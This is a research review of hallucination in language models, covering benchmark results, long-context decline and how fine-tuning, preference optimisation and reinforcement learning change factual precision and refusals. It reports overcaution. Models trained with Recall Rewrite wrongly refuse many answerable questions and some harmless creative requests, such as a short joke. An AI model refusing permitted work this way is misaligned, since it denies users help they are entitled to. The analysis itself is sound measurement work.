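Newer proprietary models differ enormously in what they do when they lack an answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. Artificial Analysis, the company behind it, runs the test on new models as they appear. It marks an answer to each question instead of checking claims in a long text, and it uses "hallucination rate" in a special sense:

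$$H = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

This is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it does not get right. By this formula, the same answers from Apertus 1.5 70B on HalluLens would give a figure of 78% instead of 59.6%.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy. In the current results, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79% at maximum effort, and the highest net score, 67.

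The net score rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, and it is zero when the two are equal. If it is simply the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable's hallucination rate follows from the other two figures:

$$H \approx \frac{79 - 67}{100 - 79} = 57\%.$$

The published scores are rounded, so the true figure could be from about 51% to 63%. Fable answered about 79% of the questions correctly and 12% wrongly, and did not fully answer the other 9%.

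The same arithmetic limits how accurate the Gemini models can be. Versions of Fable 5.2 hold the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so neither Gemini model can score above that. With a hallucination rate of 4%, their accuracy is at most about 65%, and they answered between 1% and 4% of the questions wrongly. They therefore gave no full answer to at least a third of the questions. A model that is almost never wrong when it replies may suit people who act on answers without checking them, while people who can check may prefer Fable for its higher accuracy.

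A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. The rate can also fall sharply without a large gain in knowledge. In September 2026, on the older question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate at maximum effort dropped from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Most of that drop must come from questions that the earlier model answered wrongly and GPT-6 Astra did not fully answer.

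All these models except LFM3 are proprietary flagships, and their rates run from 4% to well over 50%. Being proprietary therefore predicts very little about how a model will behave near the limits of its knowledge.

### Do some families decline faster?

The clearest comparisons of decline measure a model's faithfulness to the documents it reads, and vary the length of those documents rather than the length of its answer. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models. A program filled a database with invented facts, used templates to write documents from it, and generated questions with known answers, so no judge model was necessary. Some questions ask for one fact from one document, others require combining several documents, and others ask about people or details that the documents do not mention.

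When the documents grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points across 26 models. GLM 4.7 lost 3.2 points (86.4% to 83.2%), while Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3 (66.6% to 38.4%). Llama's rate of made-up answers to questions about things that do not exist rose by 12 points, so at least 16 of the 28 points it lost came from failing to find or combine facts that were in the documents. Some questions also get harder as the collection grows, because there are more documents to combine.

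A model that stays accurate at shorter context lengths can fail at longer ones. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7's accuracy had fallen to 57.1%, and it invented answers to 46.7% of the questions about missing things. GLM 4.6 fell from 93.3% at 32,000 tokens to 37.7% at 200,000, while Qwen3 Next 80B lost only 11.2 points over the same range. These open-weight models differ so much that an average for all open-weight models would be of little use.

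Xu and colleagues report results from a similar test, RULER, for fully open and open-weight models together. RULER asks models to find or combine items in long artificial texts. The table gives scores at 8,000 tokens and at 64,000 tokens, the longest input the OLMo models could handle.

| Model | Openness | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | Fully open | 58.3 | 26.1 | 32.2 |
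| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | Fully open | 91.3 | 61.4 | 29.9 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Fully open | 87.4 | 68.3 | 19.1 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Fully open | 91.7 | 77.0 | 14.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Open-weight | 92.6 | 70.7 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open-weight | 95.4 | 84.7 | 10.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open-weight | 94.2 | 83.7 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-weight | 93.8 | 84.6 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Open-weight | 96.7 | 96.3 | 0.4 |
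| Qwen3.5 9B | Open-weight | 96.1 | 95.8 | 0.3 |

The fully open models lost more overall, but Gemma 3 12B lost more than either Apertus model. Finding an item in a long text is a different skill from recalling facts accurately, so a poor result here does not mean that a model's long answers contain more false claims.

Studies of conversations don't consistently show whether proprietary or open-weight models decline less. In KnowMT-Bench, GPT-4o and the two Gemini models declined less than DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. On real patients' questions, Llama-3.3-70B declined less than the four proprietary models, though it also started lowest. Neither comparison includes a fully open model, so it is still unclear whether fully open models decline faster or slower than proprietary ones, over several turns or over a long answer.

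### What else differs between the groups?

The most obvious difference between the groups is model size. Within OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the average hallucination rate on HalluHard fell from 85.1% for the smallest model to 75.9% and then 71.8% as the models grew. The largest fully open models in these tests have 70 billion parameters, but developers of proprietary models rarely say how large theirs are, so researchers cannot match the groups for size. Larger models also do not always hallucinate less. In Roig's tests, Llama 3.1 70B invented answers to 49.5% of the questions about missing things even at its best setting, compared with 40.0% for the 8B version.

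Web search can change which of two models hallucinates less. On HalluHard, GPT-5.2-thinking had a lower average hallucination rate than Claude Opus 4.5 without search (53.8% compared with 60.0%), but a higher one with it (38.2% compared with 30.2%). Search reduced false references for both models, to about 7% of claims on research questions, but Opus improved far more at citing sources that supported its claims. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because Claude cites more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers, which are often PDFs that the models could not open. They tested the open-weight models only without search, because the developers' interfaces had none built in. A comparison between a proprietary assistant that searches and an open-weight model that does not therefore partly reflects a difference in product features.

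Refusal policies affect almost every score, and the kind of question affects how often models refuse. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions, some about real but little-known artworks and papers and some about invented ones. Models tended to decline questions about the invented items and guess about the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that even a trace of a real item in the training data encourages a model to guess. Two model families could therefore look equally cautious about invented items but differ on the obscure facts that people ask about.

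HalluHard only partly controls for answer length. It samples a fixed number of claims per reply, so a model does not fail more often merely because it wrote more. But a model that goes into more detail is more likely to have an obscure claim in the sample, which makes its test harder than that of a model that keeps to general rules.

Training data may put some fully open models at a disadvantage. The Apertus developers use only openly available data, leave out material with restrictive licences, and respect website owners' requests not to be crawled, even for pages that earlier crawls had collected. If competing models are trained on the excluded material, they may learn facts that are missing from Apertus's training data. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because the competitors do not publish their data.

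These results don't show that releasing data and recipes makes a model less accurate. OLMo 3 7B Instruct scored only 26.1% on RULER at 64,000 tokens, but its base model, which is just as open, scored 62.4%, so the loss came during post-training. Apertus 1.5 8B shows how such a loss can happen and be repaired. Its score at 128,000 tokens fell from 61.5% to 18.9% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning on shorter texts, then returned to 59.5% after a further round on long ones.

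Outsiders can check this sequence because the Apertus developers published checkpoints and training data. Open weights alone allow less, but they were enough for Becker and colleagues to start from Qwen's base model and replace its fine-tuning with their own. Researchers cannot do this with a proprietary model.

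## Does supervised fine-tuning teach models to state things they do not know?

Supervised fine-tuning seems to encourage false statements when the example answers contain facts that the base model cannot recall. When Becker and colleagues removed such facts from the training examples of a 4-billion-parameter model, the precision of its biographies rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. However, more than half of that gain came from the model refusing to write about people it knew little about, and its biographies contained about half as many supported claims in total.

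The hypothesis is that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to state things it does not know because it trains the model to imitate answers whether or not it knows the facts in them. Suppose a volunteer answers "What is dark matter?" and mentions that it makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Training makes this answer more likely, including the figure. If the base model can already recall the figure, it learns to use what it knows. Otherwise, one example will rarely teach it the fact, but it may still learn that a good answer includes a precise figure. If so, it will write a plausible figure when someone asks about another subject it knows little about.

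### Evidence from 2024

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tests this with short factual questions from EntityQuestions, a set built from Wikipedia facts such as the capital of a state. The researchers sorted the questions into four categories by how consistently a base version of Google's PaLM 2 answered them correctly. They then varied the share of training questions that the model had never got right.

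The model learned the unknown answers more slowly than the known ones, and its mistakes on other questions increased roughly in proportion to the number of unknown answers it had learned. Stopping training early avoided much of the harm. So did replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know", which raised accuracy from 43.0% to 61.8%. The 61.8% counts only the questions that the model still answered, so some of the improvement comes from skipping hard ones.

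Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found a similar problem in biographies. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 write training biographies of 500 people, either from memory or with retrieved documents. Retrieval raised the precision of these biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. Yet the model trained on the retrieval-based biographies was less accurate than the one trained on those written from memory, with a precision of 35.7% compared with 37.9%. The gap is small and comes from unsupported claims, which averaged 23.7 per biography compared with 21.8, while both models averaged about 13.5 supported claims.

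The effect was larger when they trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers from OpenAssistant. Precision on biographies fell from 53.1% for the base model, prompted with a few examples, to 44.7% for the trained model. Longer biographies probably explain some of this decline. The trained model stated more supported facts per biography (21.1 compared with 15.3) but about twice as many unsupported ones (26.8 compared with 13.5).

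Lin and colleagues then replaced the human answers to factual requests with answers the base model had written. Precision on biographies rose to 49.5%, with 7.3 fewer unsupported claims per biography and only 1.2 fewer supported ones. Precision did not improve on FAVA, a mixed set of questions that need factual knowledge, where it was 54.2% with the new answers and 54.4% with the human ones.

### Four tests of what a base model knows

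Becker and colleagues call training examples "knowledge-aligned" if they contain only facts the base model already knows. Nobody can read a model's knowledge directly, so any method for building such examples needs a test of what counts as known. The team compared four such methods, using the same 3,468 OpenAssistant prompts and training settings for each.

FLAME treats anything the base model writes as known. It keeps the human answer when a request needs no factual knowledge, such as a request for a summary, and otherwise uses the base model's answer, which may be false.

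Evidence Rewrite, which Becker and colleagues developed, also starts from the base model's own answer but checks each claim against Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini then writes a new answer from the supported claims. Because removing claims shortens the answer, the base model first expands it before the claims are checked.

UNIT-cut, a method from Wu and colleagues (2025), starts from the human answer and removes claims that have a low probability under the base model. This takes little compute, but a claim's probability depends on its wording and position in the text as well as on what the model knows.

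Recall Rewrite, another method from Becker and colleagues, also starts from the human answer but tests the base model with questions about each claim. GPT-5-mini writes the questions, judges the answers and rewrites the example. It can replace the whole example with a refusal if too little information remains.

### One claim through Recall Rewrite

The sentence about dark matter comes from an OpenAssistant answer. GPT-5-mini turned the claim into five questions, including roughly what percentage of the matter in the known universe is dark matter. The base version of Qwen 3 4B answered each question twice. GPT-5-mini then judged whether each of the ten answers supported the claim, contradicted it or was unrelated.

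For question $j$, let $e_j$ be the number of answers that support the claim and $d_j$ the number that contradict it. The claim counts as known if

$$|\{j : e_j \ge 1\}| \ge 2 \quad \text{and} \quad |\{j : d_j \ge 1\}| \le 2.$$

At least two questions must produce a supporting answer, and no more than two may produce a contradicting one. All ten answers put the share at 27%, so all five questions produced contradicting answers and none produced a supporting one. The rewriter deleted the figure from the sentence and kept the definition of dark matter.

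The human answer was right, because dark matter makes up about 27% of all mass and energy but about 85% of matter. Recall Rewrite removed a true claim because the model could not recall it, which is what the method is meant to do.

The test is stricter than it looks. If every answer either supports or contradicts the claim, and the answers are independent, a claim that the model recalls 90% of the time passes about 95% of the time, but one it recalls 70% of the time passes only about 48% of the time.

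The check also makes mistakes. For example, it failed a claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. A separate claim already covered Warsaw's status as the capital, so this one added only the year, which nine of the ten answers got right. The claim failed because all five questions also asked for the city, and three of them drew a wrong city. Of the 8,199 claims that failed, 1,575 had no contradicting answers and failed because GPT-5-mini judged too few answers to be supportive.

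Across the whole training set, the base model passed the test on 79% of the claims that required knowledge. Many other claims were opinions or followed from the prompt, so Recall Rewrite removed only about 13% of all claims. It also turned 302 of the answers into refusals, some of them unnecessarily. One of these answered a logic puzzle about whether someone who had eaten no food could have eaten pizza. The method had found nothing unknown in the original answer, but the rewriter still replaced it with a refusal.

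### Fewer false claims, fewer claims and more refusals

The table gives results for Qwen 3 4B on 500 prompts from each set. The numbers of unsupported claims are approximate and were calculated from the other figures.

| Training answers | Biography: refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | WildHallucinations: supported claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 1 | 2,689 | 5,100 | 34.4% | 6,452 | 79.1% |
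| OpenAssistant, unchanged | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 8,059 | 76.6% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% | 7,882 | 73.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% | 8,111 | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 7,842 | 80.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 6,157 | 84.2% |

More training data did not solve the problem. The model trained on Tülu 3, a far larger dataset than OpenAssistant, was slightly less precise on biographies than the model trained on OpenAssistant and stated about half as many supported facts. Its biographies were also much shorter, so length does not explain its low precision.

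FLAME did not help here, although it had helped the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. A much smaller base model probably writes more false answers, and FLAME trains on those answers without checking them. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) found that models became more likely to recall false statements from their own rewarded answers. Checking the claims before training, as Evidence Rewrite does, raised precision on both prompt sets.

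UNIT-cut gives the clearest evidence that a model can make fewer false claims without covering less. On biographies, UNIT-cut produced almost exactly as many supported claims as ordinary fine-tuning and about a third fewer unsupported ones, with no increase in refusals. On WildHallucinations, it produced slightly more supported claims and about a quarter fewer unsupported ones.

Recall Rewrite had the highest precision on both sets, but its results mix three effects. Comparing the models on the 248 biography prompts that both answered helps to separate them. On these prompts, the ordinary model averaged 14.7 supported and 15.6 unsupported claims, a precision of 48.5%. The Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 supported and 8.0 unsupported claims, a precision of 56.3%. So about 12 points of the 20-point difference in the table come from leaving out the people Recall Rewrite declined to describe,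 and about 8 come from more accurate answers about the others. On WildHallucinations, where Recall Rewrite refused only 55 prompts, about 3 points come from refusals and 5 from more accurate answers, by the same calculation.

Even with the 8-point gain, the model stated fewer correct facts. Its biographies contained about 40% fewer claims. It dropped about half of the false claims and 30% of the true ones, so it was at least partly selective.

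Most of the refused biographies would have been poor. The Recall Rewrite model declined to describe 252 people. The ordinary model described 248 of them, and for 224 of those, fewer than 40% of its claims were true. For example, it described the Danish archer Maja Jager as a Swedish singer who won a television talent show. The Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was the only refused subject for whom at least 70% of the ordinary model's claims were true. Refusals on WildHallucinations were less well targeted. For example, the Recall Rewrite model refused to describe the drug Lovenox, although all 21 of the ordinary model's claims about it were supported.

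Much of Recall Rewrite's lead on biographies comes from teaching the model to refuse, and less from removing unfamiliar facts from the remaining answers. When Becker and colleagues kept only 100 of the 302 refusal examples in the training data, the model refused 66 biography prompts instead of 252, and its precision fell from 56.2% to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-cut's.

The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 showed the same pattern when the researchers fine-tuned its base model on rewritten OpenAssistant answers. Precision on biographies rose from 37.3% to 47.3%, while refusals rose from 3 to 120 and supported claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730.

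### Changing only the share of known claims

The methods differ in more than which facts they remove. For instance, GPT-5-mini wrote the Recall Rewrite examples while volunteers wrote the original ones, and style could affect accuracy. Becker and colleagues therefore made three versions of the Recall Rewrite data, each with the same prompts, 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. Among the claims that required knowledge, they kept only known ones in the first version, equal numbers of known and unknown ones in the second, and only unknown ones in the third.

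| Known claims | Claims per training answer | Biography: refusals | Supported claims | Precision | WildHallucinations: refusals | Supported claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 97 | 5,418 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 45 | 5,806 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 22 | 4,458 | 79.0% |

The version with only known claims produced the most precise model on both prompt sets, as the hypothesis predicts. But the 0% and 50% versions barely differ, and the 0% version should have been clearly worse if each unknown claim did a similar amount of harm. This does not fit well with the steady increase in errors that Gekhman and colleagues found with short questions.

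Differences in answer length may hide part of the harm. The researchers did not hold the number of claims per training answer constant, and the 0% version had the fewest because unknown claims are rarer. The model trained on it wrote about 12 claims per answer on WildHallucinations, compared with about 16 for the other two models. Shorter answers tend to be more precise. Length is less likely to explain why the 100% version did best, since its training answers were the longest.

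Another possibility is that unknown claims mainly interfere with learning when to refuse. All three versions contained 302 refusals, but the resulting models refused 214, 13 and 4 biography prompts. In the 100% version, the training answers contain only facts the model can recall, so a lack of recall is a useful sign that it should refuse. The other two versions include confident answers full of facts it cannot recall, which makes that sign unreliable. This would explain why half unknown claims did about as much damage as all unknown claims.

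If so, the 12-point gap on biographies comes mostly from refusals. In the comparison by prompt, excluding the people whom the Recall Rewrite model refused to describe raised the ordinary model's precision by about the same amount. Scoring only the prompts that all three models answered would show how much of the gap remains.

Becker and colleagues' tests of stricter filters come closer to isolating the effect of unknown claims in the answers. They fixed the number of refusal examples at 100 and compared the standard rule with one that required three questions in which both answers supported the claim. The two models refused almost the same number of biography prompts (66 and 65), but the stricter rule raised precision from 43.9% to 49.8% and supported claims from 2,989 to 3,198. So for biographies, removing claims that the model recalls only some of the time seems to improve its answers as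 well as its refusals. On WildHallucinations, the stricter rule left precision about the same and reduced supported claims from 6,006 to 5,206.

### Right and wrong refusals

A model that refuses more often will decline more questions it should not answer, but also some that it could answer. UnknownBench measures both effects with three question sets, each half answerable and half unanswerable. The unanswerable questions in FalseQA contain false premises, those in NEC ask about invented concepts, and those in RefuNQ replace a noun in a real question with something that does not exist.

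Becker and colleagues report what share of refusals were right and what share of unanswerable questions each model refused. From these figures it is possible to work out how often the models refused answerable questions:

| Question set | Ordinary SFT: refused unanswerable | Refused answerable | Recall Rewrite: refused unanswerable | Refused answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 56.6% | 11.5% | 64.1% | 22.5% |
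| NEC | 43.9% | 11.7% | 66.3% | 26.6% |
| RefuNQ | 50.7% | 24.2% | 79.1% | 47.3% |

Recall Rewrite roughly doubled the rate of wrong refusals on all three sets. On RefuNQ, the model refused nearly half of the questions it should have answered. On NEC and RefuNQ, it still became better at distinguishing questions it should refuse from those it should answer, as correct refusals rose by more percentage points than wrong ones. On FalseQA, correct refusals rose by 7.5 points and wrong ones by 11, so overall accuracy fell from 72.6% to 70.8%.

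The ordinary model refused around half of these unanswerable questions but only four of 500 biographies. Similarly, the larger models in the HalluHard study guessed more readily about obscure real things than about invented ones. UnknownBench is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to questions about an obscure real person.

The Recall Rewrite model also refused some tasks that need no facts. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions about format, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly creative ones, including a request for a short joke about someone who works at the US tax office. These refusals account for its entire drop in score on that test. Mistakes by the rewriter are a likely cause, since it had replaced a joke and a drawing of a cat in the training data with refusals. On mathematics and coding tests, the model performed about as well as models trained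 with the other methods.

### Does fine-tuning damage facts the model already knew?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, propose instead that learning new facts disturbs the stored versions of similar old ones. This damage would cause the model to give wrong answers even if it had not learned to guess.

Researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 questions that it could reliably answer and 8,000 that it could not. They then tested it on other questions that it had reliably answered before training. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When they trained it only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two models with seven and eight billion parameters ended at 85–86% after training on the mixed data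 and 95–97% after training on known facts alone.

To find the cause, they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had realistic names, such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Invented facts are certain to be new to the model, which is also why *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) uses a synthetic dataset.

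Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million realistic invented names. The loss with random identifiers was between 0 and 4 points at every scale, even though the model had learned all the new facts. Names that mixed real and random parts caused losses in between. With 10,000 facts of each type, the losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, rising with the similarity between the invented names and real cities in the model's internal representations.

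Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. Each subject has a vector $k$ that represents it inside the network, and each possible answer has a vector $u$. A training step on a new subject with answer $a$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject by

$$\delta_y = \eta \, \langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u} \rangle \, \langle k_{\text{new}},\; k_{\text{old}} \rangle,$$

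where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece as well, because the model represents both as Italian-sounding cities. A random identifier has much less in common with Milan, so it has little effect. The formula predicts which facts will suffer more, but not by how much.

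The experiment is good evidence that interference causes forgetting, but weaker evidence against the guessing hypothesis. Kaplan and colleagues argue that a learned habit of guessing should do equal harm with either kind of name, but their test counts only errors on facts the model used to know. A model that had learned to guess about unfamiliar subjects could still answer correctly about Milan. It might also learn to guess only about strings that look like random identifiers.

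The two explanations may apply to different errors. Forgetting can explain why a fine-tuned model gets a familiar city wrong. It does not easily explain why a model invents a singing career for an archer whom the base model probably knew little about, or why Becker and colleagues' three versions of the training data produced such different refusal rates.

Forgetting also seems modest with realistic training data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Its accuracy on known facts ended at 79.5%, only 2.6 points below the base model, though 7.4 points below the best level any of their models reached during training.

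Their remedies change the training method rather than the data. "Self-distillation" penalizes the model during training when its predictions move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the 15-point loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Updating only the model's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, also protected old facts, but it stopped the model from learning new ones. It was also less reliable in the larger models, where they had to train only a single component of those layers.

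One result suggests that training only on well-known facts can make a model worse at answering questions about facts it barely knows. The small Qwen model could initially answer about 16% of such questions. After training on well-known facts alone, it answered only 4–5%, compared with about 14% after training on the mixed data. A similar effect may contribute to the loss of supported claims under Recall Rewrite, although nobody has tested this.

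### Missing facts and facts a model cannot retrieve

A fact can be "unknown" because the model hasn't stored it or because the model fails to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as stored if the model can produce it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. They count it as known only if the model answers each of four questions about it correctly in more than half of its attempts. Two of the questions run in reverse, for example by naming the club where Oasis first played and asking for the band.

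By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 store 95–98% of the facts but cannot directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. Obscure facts are the main difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro stores 94.5% of facts from the least-read pages and 99.5% from the most-read ones. Of the facts it stores, it can directly recall 63.3% of those from the least-read pages and 84.6% of those from the most-read. When models reason before answering, they recover 40–65% of the facts that they store but cannot directly recall.

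Small models stored fewer of the facts. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of them, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to store 23%. The Qwen and OLMo models in Becker and colleagues' experiments are between these sizes, so they had probably failed to store many of their unknown claims. A frontier model might store most of its unknown claims from an encyclopedia but struggle to retrieve them. In that case, training on these claims could teach it to retrieve them better rather than to guess, and Recall Rewrite would delete useful examples. But Calderon and colleagues tested only facts from Wikipedia, and models may store far fewer facts from less familiar sources.

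It is hard to predict what knowledge-aligned training would do for the models that most people use. Becker and colleagues tested it only on models with four and seven billion parameters, using English examples from the first turn of each conversation. Each test prompt asked about a single person or thing. They did not measure whether the benefit lasts into later turns or remains after the preference optimisation and reinforcement learning that normally follow supervised fine-tuning.

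Cost is probably not the main obstacle to a larger test. Processing the 3,468 examples cost about $44 in GPT-5-mini fees. At the same rate, the roughly 939,000 prompts in Tülu 3 would cost about $12,000, plus the cost of running the base model. The wrong refusals may be harder to fix. As a simple first step, Becker and colleagues suggest stopping the rewriter from refusing when it has found no unknown claim to remove.

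## What do preference optimisation and reinforcement learning change?

The share of supported claims in OLMo 3 7B Instruct's biographies rose from 30.7% after supervised fine-tuning to 45.7% after DPO and 51.8% after reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, the number of people the model declined to describe rose from 9 to 229 out of 500. Those refusals could explain most of the improvement. On WildHallucinations, where the model seldom refused, the share of supported claims hardly changed.

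### The OLMo 3 Instruct recipe

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI made the model. Its supervised fine-tuning started from the first checkpoint of a separate reasoning model, OLMo 3 Think, rather than directly from the base model. The team produced that checkpoint by training the base model on about 2.3 million examples with written-out reasoning, then fine-tuned it on about 2.2 million examples without the reasoning. Starting from the reasoning checkpoint raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8, and the answers stayed short. None of the ten benchmarks measures the accuracy of long factual answers.

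For DPO, the team used about 260,000 prompts and made preference pairs in two main ways. In one, the preferred response came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, without a judge. In the other, GPT-4.1 judged responses from several models, always including weak ones, and the worst became the rejected response. The mix also includes 10,000 longer conversations in which the preferred and rejected versions differ only in the last reply.

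Before filtering, the preferred response was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one in about a fifth of the pairs. The team limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs, but not in pairs on other subjects, such as mathematics and science.

The reinforcement learning stage used about 172,000 prompts: 64,000 in mathematics, 38,000 with precise instructions, 20,000 in coding and 50,000 in general chat. Programs check the mathematical answers, the code and whether responses follow the precise instructions. For chat, Qwen 3 32B scores each response between 0 and 1, comparing it with a reference answer if there is one. The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) therefore fits only part of this stage.

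About 12,000 of the chat prompts are college-level questions with expert-written answers, so the training sometimes rewards correct facts. But none of the rewards are based on checking the individual claims in a long answer against evidence. Becker and colleagues refer to "factuality-oriented DPO or RLVR" when discussing this model, which overstates how directly it was trained for accuracy.

### Results after each stage

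Becker and colleagues tested the three public checkpoints on 500 prompts from each set.

| Checkpoint | WildHallucinations: refusals | Supported claims | Precision | Biography: refusals | Supported claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7 | 6,939 | 77.9% | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% |
| DPO | 25 | 7,566 | 76.6% | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% |
| RLVR | 29 | 7,235 | 78.5% | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% |

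The changes on WildHallucinations, a fall of 1.3 points followed by a rise of 1.9, are small enough to be chance. If we guess that precision varies between answers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the difference between two independent averages of about 480 answers has a standard error of 1.3 points. Comparing answers to the same prompts would reduce that error, but the changes would still be weak evidence of a real effect.

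The biography changes are too large to dismiss in this way, but part of the gain may be recovered accuracy that the model lost earlier. The same base model reached 37.3% after the small OpenAssistant fine-tuning, well above the official SFT checkpoint's 30.7%.

### Separating refusals from better answers

The version of FActScore that credits refusals rose from 34.7 to 66.3 and then 72.4 on biographies. To find the average precision of the biographies that the model did write, let $F$ be this score, $N$ the number of prompts and $r$ the number of refusals. Each refusal contributed 100 points, so the mean over the answered prompts is

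$$\bar{P} = \frac{N F - 100\,r}{N - r}.$$

For the SFT checkpoint, this gives $(500 \times 34.7 - 900)/491 = 33.5\%$. The table shows the result for each checkpoint, along with an estimate of the number of claims per answer, which is the number of supported claims divided by precision and then by the number of answers. The estimates leave out claims that the judge could neither confirm nor refute.

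| Prompts and checkpoint | Answered | Mean precision per answer | Claims per answer | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography, SFT | 491 | 33.5% | 30.8 | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Biography, DPO | 300 | 43.8% | 38.1 | 17.4 | 20.7 |
| Biography, RLVR | 271 | 49.1% | 34.6 | 17.9 | 16.7 |
| WildHallucinations, SFT | 493 | 75.3% | 18.1 | 14.1 | 4.0 |
| WildHallucinations, DPO | 475 | 75.3% | 20.8 | 15.9 | 4.9 |
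| WildHallucinations, RLVR | 471 | 77.1% | 19.6 | 15.4 | 4.2 |

Most of the rise in the credited score comes from the credit given for refusals. If the final model had refused to describe 229 people but described the others no more accurately than the SFT checkpoint did on average, it would still have scored 64.0. That accounts for 29 of the 38 points gained.

The mean precision per answer rose by 15.6 points, but the mean can rise without any answer improving. The SFT checkpoint's average covers 491 people, while the final model's covers only the 271 it described. Suppose the final model refused the same 9 people as the SFT checkpoint and 220 more. If the SFT checkpoint's biographies of those 220 people averaged 14% precision, its average for the remaining 271 was already 49.1%, and refusals explain the entire gain. For the DPO checkpoint, the figure corresponding to 14% is 17%.

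ChatGPT's biographies of the most obscure people showed that values this low are possible. Qwen 3 4B, after ordinary fine-tuning on OpenAssistant, is a closer comparison because its biographies had almost the same mean precision as those of OLMo's SFT checkpoint (33.6%). For the people whom the more cautious Recall Rewrite model refused to describe, only about 22% of the OpenAssistant-tuned model's claims were supported. If OLMo's refusals were equally well targeted, they would account for roughly 10 of the 15.6 points, and better answers would account for the other 6. This is only a rough estimate, because it applies one model's figure to another.

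Some of the change must come from the answers themselves. The DPO checkpoint's biographies of 300 people contained 5,230 supported facts, while the SFT checkpoint's biographies of everyone it described contained 4,638. DPO therefore added at least 592 supported facts on those 300 prompts. This gain in coverage could come from longer biographies as well as from more reliable recall.

The gain in precision from DPO to RLVR is harder to explain by refusals alone. Assuming the final model wrote only about people the DPO checkpoint had also written about, it dropped 29 of them. Even if the DPO checkpoint had scored zero on all 29, its average precision on the other 271 would have been 48.5%, slightly below the final model's 49.1%. If it had scored 22% on the 29, that average would have been 46.2%, about three points below the final model's. The final model also made about four fewer unsupported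 claims per biography, while the number of supported claims barely changed.

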